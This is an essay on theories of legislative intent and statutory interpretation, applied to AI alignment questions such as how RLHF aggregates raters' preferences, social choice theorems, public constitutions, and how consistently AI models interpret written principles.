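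Gluck and Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff members from both parties, both chambers and several committees for *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), the largest study of how Congress drafts statutes. They asked whether drafters knew and used canons, the interpretive rules that courts apply. They also asked about legislative history and the delegation of decisions to agencies.

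The drafters knew some canons better as ideas than by their Latin names, such as *expressio unius*, the rule that a list of some things implies the exclusion of others. Gluck and Bressman report that drafters knew other rules but rejected them. Courts presume, for example, that every word in a statute adds something, but drafters repeat themselves to satisfy political interests. Drafters also rejected the presumption that a word has the same meaning throughout a statute, and the use of dictionaries. They relied on a few rules because they knew courts used them, and Gluck and Bressman call these "feedback canons". One was the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024.

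Drafters considered some kinds of legislative history more important than others. Doerfler writes that Gluck and Bressman advise courts to weigh each kind as drafters do.

The results are a problem for judges who justify a canon by saying that Congress writes with it in mind, but they are much weaker evidence of a collective intent. The respondents were staff members, who do not vote on bills, and the value they place on committee reports cannot show that members of Congress authorised those reports to represent their intent. To test Solan's condition, researchers would need to ask members whether they accept a committee's account of a bill they voted for. Even if members generally trusted committees, that would not show what anyone intended a particular clause to mean.

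The drafters do not share a single view either. In a second article (2014), Bressman and Gluck reported that personnel, structure and procedure shape the details of drafting. Lawyers in the Offices of Legislative Counsel, who serve both parties, write most of the text, and the article describes a disconnect between that text and the policy behind it. Manning's *Inside Congress's Mind* (2015) argues that the survey does not change the case for scepticism. On Manning's account, textualists, legal realists, pragmatists and even many purposivists start from the same premise, that Congress has no actual intention about the kind of difficult question that usually reaches a court.

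### A plan shared by the whole assembly

Richard Ekins's book *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012) gives an account of legislative intent that does not depend on trusting a committee. According to Law & Liberty's review of the book, *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?*, Ekins holds that sceptics have defeated only a caricature in which legislative intent is a sum of individual intentions. He bases his own account on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of shared plans. In this theory, two people paint a house together if each intends that they paint it, partly because the other does, and their plans for the details fit together. Their reasons can differ, for example if one wants a smarter house and the other wants company, but they need to agree on a colour or on a way of choosing one.

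Ekins argues that legislators share a standing plan to change the law by considering proposals and voting on them under agreed rules. The winning proposal becomes the plan of the whole assembly, and even members who voted against it regard the result as the legislature's act. Legislators also see the text as a way to communicate a change in the law, rather than as the change itself. On this view, a judge could look for the scheme that was before the members and that they could all understand, but could not use a sponsor's private hopes.

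Grinsell's *The Best of All Possible Congresses*, another review of the book, applies Ekins's view to Indiana's 2015 religious freedom law. Critics accused the law of permitting discrimination against gay people, and its defenders replied that it was based on similar laws elsewhere, including a federal one. Grinsell argues that Indiana's law drew more criticism than the others because people care what a legislature intends. They plainly do, but the critics may have been objecting to what Indiana's legislators wanted the law to achieve. That would not show that the legislators agreed on what its words meant.

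Poggi (2020), in *Against the conversational model of legal interpretation*, distinguishes intending to say something from intending to say one thing in particular. A speaker in ordinary conversation intends both. Poggi grants that a theory like Bratman's may show how a whole parliament, including the losing side, intends to enact something. But most legislators do not read most of what they vote on, and those who have not read a bill intend only to pass it, whatever it contains. Legislators may also compromise on a phrase because it is unclear enough for a majority to accept. Poggi's example is a federal statute that adds five years in prison for anyone who "uses" a firearm during a drug-trafficking crime. A defendant who trades a gun for drugs has used it, but not as a weapon.

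Ekins has a fair answer to the objection that legislators don't read bills, because people can adopt a plan without studying it, as passengers on a coach tour adopt the itinerary. Deliberate vagueness is harder for him to answer. If half the majority wants "uses" to cover trading and the other half does not, their plans don't fit together on that point, so they fail Bratman's condition for shared intention. They share only a plan to enact the word and let someone else decide what it covers.

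*The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) reports that Poggi also rejects the main rival accounts. In Poggi's view, a legislature's intention cannot be the sum of the majority's intentions, because the law attributes a statute to the whole legislature. It also cannot be what the legislature would have intended, because nobody actually intended that. This leaves Poggi with a shared intention to take part in a procedure and accept that its result will be law. That intention supports the assumption that the text states legal rules, but a judge cannot tell from it which rules they are.

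Rabanos and Spaić go further and argue that a text can be law without any intention behind its words. In November 2023 a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an ordinance that the 35-member council had passed. The councillor had used a 49-word prompt and had not told the others where the draft came from. On Solan's account, the council would have had little drafter's intent to adopt. The case is good evidence that legislators can enact words that no person wrote, but they still voted, so the intention that Poggi accepts was present.

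*Legislation, Planning and Deliberation* also attributes intent to a legislature that persists over time, so an intention can outlast the legislators who formed it. If later members leave a statute in place, the article treats them as still pursuing roughly the original aim, because they know more about how the statute has worked and could amend or repeal it. This would weaken Easterbrook's objection that judges should not act for an expired Congress. But later members may leave a statute alone because they cannot agree on a replacement, or because no proposal reaches the floor.

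### A useful fiction

If legislators share only an intention to enact a text, judges have a problem, because they cannot read statutes without attributing further intentions to the legislature. The War Powers Resolution requires the President to withdraw forces from hostilities within sixty days unless Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, but nobody thinks that declaration satisfies the condition today. Doerfler uses the example to show that readers work out what Congress was saying from what it was trying to do.

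Goldsworthy (2021), in *Legislative Intentions in Antonin Scalia's and Bryan Garner's Textualism*, uses a similar point against textualists. Scalia, the Supreme Court's leading textualist, and Garner, a lexicographer, denied that legislatures can intend anything except to enact texts. Goldsworthy argues that if they had held strictly to this view, they could not have used context and purpose to resolve ambiguities or correct drafting errors, as they did.

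Doerfler proposes treating legislative intent as a fiction with rules. When children play cops and robbers, "Mary has a gun" can be true in the game because Mary is holding a twig. Similarly, a judge pretends that a statute had one author, and may attribute an intention to Congress only if a reader would attribute it to anyone who had written those words. The reader may use only context that is obvious to the public as well as to legislators. Doerfler therefore rejects Gluck and Bressman's advice to follow the drafters, and says that judges who privilege what legislators knew are eavesdropping on a conversation that was supposed to include citizens. If judges look beyond enacted law and earlier rulings at all, Doerfler argues, they have at least as much reason to consult news coverage as a committee report. Doerfler is stricter here than Easterbrook, who would let judges use a committee report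 to determine what fraction "substantially all" stood for.

### Congress and the courts

Victoria Nourse thinks the debate about collective minds is a distraction. In *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* (2016), she calls the objection that Congress cannot form a collective intent "cheap intent skepticism". She argues that groups act and make decisions, and that people who look for legislative intent are really looking for the meaning of those decisions. She would replace the word "intent" with "decision", which lawyers already use for the rulings of divided courts.

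A judge who follows Nourse uses Congress's own rules to find when it settled a question. Later decisions about the text count for more than earlier ones, and the speeches of members who lost the argument do not count as authority, just as a lawyer would not cite a dissent as a court's ruling. This helps in reading an unclear phrase, but it helps less with a case the text does not cover, because Poggi and Doerfler already accept that Congress decides to adopt certain words, and it may have decided nothing else.

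Nourse also points out that lawyers do not dismiss the Supreme Court's rulings on the ground that nine Justices lack a single intent. If a legislature's intent is a fiction because the legislature has many members, a court's intent should be one too. Easterbrook in effect accepted this in 1982, when he argued that majority votes on the Court can cycle and that critics should not expect the Court to be consistent. Both he and Nourse rely on the fact that a body with no single mind can still produce a text that binds people.

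Judges who join a majority opinion endorse its reasons, whereas legislators who vote for the same bill may have opposite reasons for doing so. A later judge who extends a precedent can therefore rely on reasoning the majority accepted. This difference between courts and legislatures shrinks when most of the judges agree on the outcome but no opinion wins a majority because they disagree on the reasons.

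Vermeule (2003), in *The Judiciary Is a They, Not an It*, finds it ironic that legal theorists have written so much about the many minds in Congress while treating judges as a single person. Some textualists argue that if judges stick to the text, Congress will learn to draft more carefully. This could work if nearly all judges did it for years, but one judge who ignores committee reports while colleagues keep reading them will teach Congress nothing. Vermeule calls it a fallacy of division to assume that a method that would be best for all judges together must be best for each of them. The reverse error is also possible, since a court might do better with a mixture of textualists and purposivists than with either alone. Vermeule doubts that judges could keep to one method for long, given how persistently they have disagreed, but admits that the evidence for this is informal.

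The criticism does not apply to theories on which the Constitution requires each judge to read statutes in a particular way, whatever other judges do. Easterbrook's argument that only the enacted text is law is one such theory. Vermeule objects to these theories on the ground that the Constitution contains very little about methods of interpretation.

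## Whether shared human values can be specified for AI

AI researchers rarely cite Easterbrook. Even *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), which borrows courts' interpretive canons for AI, takes them from Scalia and Garner. Most writers on AI approach conflicting preferences through social choice theory, as Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) did early on. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) treats fairly combining individual views as one way to align AI with a whole society. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) describes its main result as a "reincarnation" of Arrow's theorem and quotes the writer Brian Christian's remark that "every machine-learning system is a kind of parliament". A smaller group starts from legal theory, and Easterbrook's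 claim that laws have no spirit challenges their proposals.

### How RLHF combines preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) explains the basic version, in which people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. They then train the AI model to produce answers that score highly. The method assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same true scores, apart from random error. If people disagree because their values differ, the reward model still gives each answer one score, so it combines their preferences by a rule that nobody deliberately chose.

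Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies two impossibility theorems to RLHF. From Arrow's theorem, Mishra concludes that no "unique voting rule" can train an AI model while treating all raters equally. But the theorem isn't about uniqueness. It shows that no rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, and plenty of rules that treat voters equally meet most of them. Mishra's practical advice, that companies should disclose how they combine raters' preferences, is sound anyway, because it requires only that reasonable rules can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

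| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count puts C first, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in the majority cycle, A's over B, and puts B first. Two companies with identical raters could therefore train different models without either making a mistake.

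Mishra's other theorem comes from the economist Amartya Sen. Some choices, such as the colour of a person's walls, are that person's own business, and a group should not overrule them. Sen proved that no rule for making group choices can protect this right for even two people, whatever everyone's preferences, and also never choose an option that everyone likes less than another. In his example, a prude and a lewd reader have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the lewd reader enjoy it. The lewd reader wants to read it, but would prefer that the prude read it. The prude's right rules out the prude reading the book, and the lewd reader's right rules out nobody reading it. The only option left is for the lewd reader to read it, but both would rather the prude did.

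Mishra adapts the example to AI, but the new version contains no contradiction. The AI can describe a political party as fascist, not fascist, or too complicated for either label. From best to worst, rater A ranks these answers "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and rater B ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". If A may rule out "fascist" in favour of "complicated", and B may rule out "complicated" in favour of "not fascist", only "not fascist" remains. Since that is B's favourite, the raters can't both prefer another answer. A contradiction would arise only if B ranked "fascist" first and "complicated" last, which would be odd for someone who wants to defend the party.

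Mishra also concludes that any AI trained by RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension". This is much stronger than Sen's theorem, which shows only that every rule fails somebody on some preference profile. A rule might still fail nobody on the preferences people really have. Lupia and McCubbins objected to the same kind of inference in arguments about legislatures. Sen's contradiction also depends on people caring what others read. If users care only about the answers they receive, a system can give different users different answers and respect them all. Mishra recommends something similar, a family of models for particular groups and tasks.

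### Choosing what raters compare

RLHF could reproduce agenda control. Suppose three raters rank answers A, B and C as the three legislators did: ABC, BCA and CAB. A developer fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score and uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict how often raters will prefer one to the other. If A's score is *a* and B's is *b*, the predicted share of raters who prefer A to B is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)), so equal scores mean an even split.

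If the developer samples the three pairs equally often, the three answers get equal scores, and the model predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split two to one on each. If the developer instead samples the A-B pair twice as often as the others, A wins most of the extra comparisons, and the best-fitting scores become about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. By symmetry, the developer can give any answer the highest score by choosing which pair to sample more often.

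| Pair sampled twice as often | Order of scores |
|---|---|
| None | All equal |
| A-B | A, C, B |
| B-C | B, A, C |
| C-A | C, B, A |

When the A-B pair gets the extra comparisons, A outscores C even though two of the three raters prefer C. The scores rank the options A, C, B, an order no rater holds. The model predicts that raters will choose A over C about 53 percent of the time, but they actually do so 33 percent of the time. The developer may not have intended this, since some pairs can come up more often by accident. It happens because no single set of scores fits these raters. If one did, the developer would recover it with enough data, however often each pair came up.

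Which answers the developer includes can affect the ranking even when there is no cycle. Suppose six of ten raters prefer A to B, and the developer adds a slightly worse copy of B, which all ten place just below the original. If the developer samples all pairs equally, a Bradley-Terry model orders answers by the number of comparisons they win, as a Borda count does. A wins 12 comparisons and B wins 14, ten of them against its own copy, so B outscores A. Conitzer and colleagues warn that near-duplicates may be common among a chatbot's answers, and that some standard approaches to RLHF implicitly use the Borda count.

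They recommend making the voting rule explicit. In one proposal, several people rank the answers to each question, a rule chosen in advance combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. They accept that any such rule must violate one of Arrow's conditions, and they would give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Social choice theory then helps developers compare the trade-offs between rules. Some rules give results that near-duplicate answers don't affect, and some discourage strategic voting. If three raters' honest scores for an answer are 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, the first rater can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6.

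This answer works better for developers than for judges, because a developer can decide which alternatives to put to the raters and publish the list, while a judge who relaxes independence still has to work out which alternatives a past legislature would have considered. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) continues the work on weakening the conditions and cites both Conitzer and colleagues and Mishra. It is less clear that AI companies will adopt any of this work. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most alignment techniques still train models to follow company-written policies or to satisfy individual users.

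### Following only what society agrees on

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, reply differently to Arrow's theorem. They state the theorem without its conditions, which makes it sound stronger than it is, but their reply doesn't depend on that. Society may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. They call an AI system socially aligned if it never goes against this partial ranking. They expect broad agreement, for instance, on saving lives and on not actively discriminating against minorities.

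Unanimous preferences can't form a cycle, because if everyone prefers A to B and B to C, everyone prefers A to C. But unanimity is rare, so Korinek and Balwit suggest that near-universal agreement might be enough. That would make cycles possible again. Four options are enough for three-quarters majorities to cycle, and twenty are enough for majorities of 95 percent. An AI model can answer most questions in far more than twenty ways. Such a cycle would need an unlikely pattern of disagreement. A more ordinary problem, which Korinek and Balwit acknowledge, is that larger groups tend to agree on less.

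They would leave some of the remaining questions to the people who build and run AI systems, and others to political institutions. Easterbrook similarly leaves cases outside a statute to agencies, the common law or private decision. But an AI model often has no older body of rules to fall back on. If a user asks it a contested moral question, it can take a side, set out several views or refuse, and people will disagree about which it should do.

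Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to find shared principles for constitutional AI by asking the public. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its answers using written principles, then judges which of two answers fits a principle better. According to He and colleagues, about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Statements that won enough support across groups with different opinions went into a "public constitution".

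The participants had proposed that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, but also that it should not learn the principles of "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The developers tried to filter out such conflicts. Some of the remaining principles were very vague, such as an instruction to choose the "most acceptable" response. Legislators likewise compromise on phrases that each side can interpret differently, and people who vote for the same vague principle may want different behaviour from an AI.

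### What humanity would want if it knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed in 2004 that AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". In the definition that Korinek and Balwit quote, this is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", and had "grown up farther together". The full proposal applies only to matters on which these wishes converge.

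Judging by their definitions, coherent extrapolated volition resembles imaginative reconstruction but is more ambitious. A judge imagines the same legislators facing a new case, while Yudkowsky's proposal also imagines the people having more knowledge and a longer shared history.

More knowledge would settle some disputes, such as whether a policy works, but it could also create a cycle. In the earlier example, all three legislators ranked A last when they were unsure what it would do, and B beat both alternatives. If they found out and returned to their original rankings, the cycle would return. The result might also depend on what people learned first and whom they grew up with, much as the result of a vote depends on the agenda. Because the proposal requires wishes to converge, it doesn't have to invent a winner in such cases, but it also gives no guidance on them. Johnson's redesigned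 test for legislatures has the same strength and weakness.

Easterbrook's other objections apply more strongly to humanity than to Congress. He complained that a judge who reconstructs the wishes of an expired Congress invents both the question and the answer. The judge can at least consult the real legislators' votes and speeches, but the idealised people in Yudkowsky's extrapolation have left no such record. They have not authorised anything either. A defender could fairly reply that the proposal is about what AI should aim at and is not a claim to legal authority, but somebody would still have to decide when the extrapolation was good enough to act on.

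### Learning values from the law

In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) proposes that AI learn society's values from statutes, regulations and court opinions. Nay calls law the "most democratic encapsulation" of the values of the people it governs. Philosophers disagree about ethics and have no accepted procedure for choosing between theories or updating the choice as opinions change, whereas legislatures and courts have such procedures. Nay adds that legislation reveals attitudes. For example, a ban on employment discrimination suggests that the public disapproves of it, and a ban on using a phone while driving suggests that people think it is dangerous.

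One of Nay's main goals is that AI should "follow the spirit of the law", but Easterbrook denies that laws have a spirit. He gives the example of a ban that passed only because it gave private citizens no right to sue. An AI might learn from the ban that society wants the conduct stopped, and then help to stop it by every lawful means. It would be repeating the mistake of a court that adds the right to sue, because it would have learned what the ban's supporters wanted but not what its opponents got in return.

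Nay responds to the complaint that interest groups shape legislation by arguing that politicians who misjudge public opinion risk losing their jobs, so a statute works rather like a weighted average of opinion polls. This is plausible for a prominent law on a single question, such as phone use while driving, but much less so for a bargain between opposing interests, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Voters also can't punish a legislator for a clause they don't know about.

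Nay defends law as a better source of values than the alternatives, even if it is an imperfect one. Nay concedes that law partly reflects who has held power, that the article covers only American law, and that public law is better at showing what AI should avoid than what it should pursue. But Nay argues that surveys depend on their wording and that the beliefs of AI developers have no democratic authority. Easterbrook's argument doesn't show that either alternative is better than law. It does suggest that AI should learn which acts the law forbids and permits, and be much more cautious about inferring the values behind those rules. Nay also wants only humans to make law, and an AI that extends a statute's spirit to new cases comes close to making law itself.

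The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that judges should read the law as expressing principles, rather than search for lawmakers' values, and should decide hard cases by the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole. His theory does not require a collective intent, because a judge can find a principle in a statute even if the legislators who passed it were only trading favours. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares this theory to constitutional AI, since in both an interpreter applies general principles to cases that nobody foresaw. But the interpreter has to judge which principles justify the law best, and Caputo recognises that this raises the question of whose values should guide the choice. If the interpreter is an AI model, its training will have shaped that judgment.

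Kolt and colleagues survey this work, which they call "legal alignment": designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. They present law as a "lower bound" on acceptable behaviour, a more modest claim than Nay's and easier to defend against Easterbrook's argument. They also say that designers must choose between textualism and purposivism, a choice judges have argued about for decades. A company could now make that choice for millions of users at once.

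### Whether AI models read the same rule the same way

He and colleagues tested how consistently AI models apply written principles. They reworded 56 principles from Claude's constitution as rules and asked five openly available models to judge, yes or no, whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85 percent. A four-to-one split counts as disagreement here, so the models were not necessarily close to evenly divided.

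The researchers then told all five models to use the same method of interpretation. They tried twelve methods, made up of a narrow reading modelled on textualism, a broad one modelled on purposivism, and ten based on courts' canons. They tested these on the five rules that had divided the panel most, using 5,000 conversations. The models generally disagreed most, or nearly most, when they were given no method. How much the methods helped depended on the rule, and only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit. Without a method, the models leaned towards broad readings, which are closer to purposivism than to Easterbrook's approach.

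Rewriting the rules had a larger effect, though in an easier test. In place of five different models, He and colleagues used a single model and gave it the twelve methods in turn, as if it were twelve judges. Another model proposed new wordings for five rules that divided these judges, and the researchers looked for versions that reduced disagreement. They measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when all the judges agree, to 1, when they split evenly. The averages for three of the rules, over 5,000 conversations that had played no part in the rewriting, were:

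| Original rule | Before | Rewritten rule | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty" and similar treatment | 0.265 | "not promote or condone" them | 0.027 |
| "respect everyone's privacy, independence, reputation" and other rights | 0.345 | "not infringe upon" them | 0.096 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | 0.413 | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.033 |

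Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change of meaning in the chosen versions. But the first two rewrites turn a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. Judges could reasonably differ over whether a soup recipe discourages torture, but it plainly doesn't promote torture. Some of the gain in agreement may therefore come from asking less of the AI. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule matches what its author intended.

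Agreement among judges about how to apply a rule doesn't show that the rule captures values people share. If a rule required answers to have an even number of words, every judge could agree on whether an answer obeyed it, but the rule wouldn't express anyone's values. People can also share a value and disagree about how it applies, as when people who all value privacy disagree about whether a particular answer respects it. Agreement among AI models is even weaker evidence of shared values, because models trained on similar text may interpret a rule the same way for reasons unrelated to how the public would interpret it.
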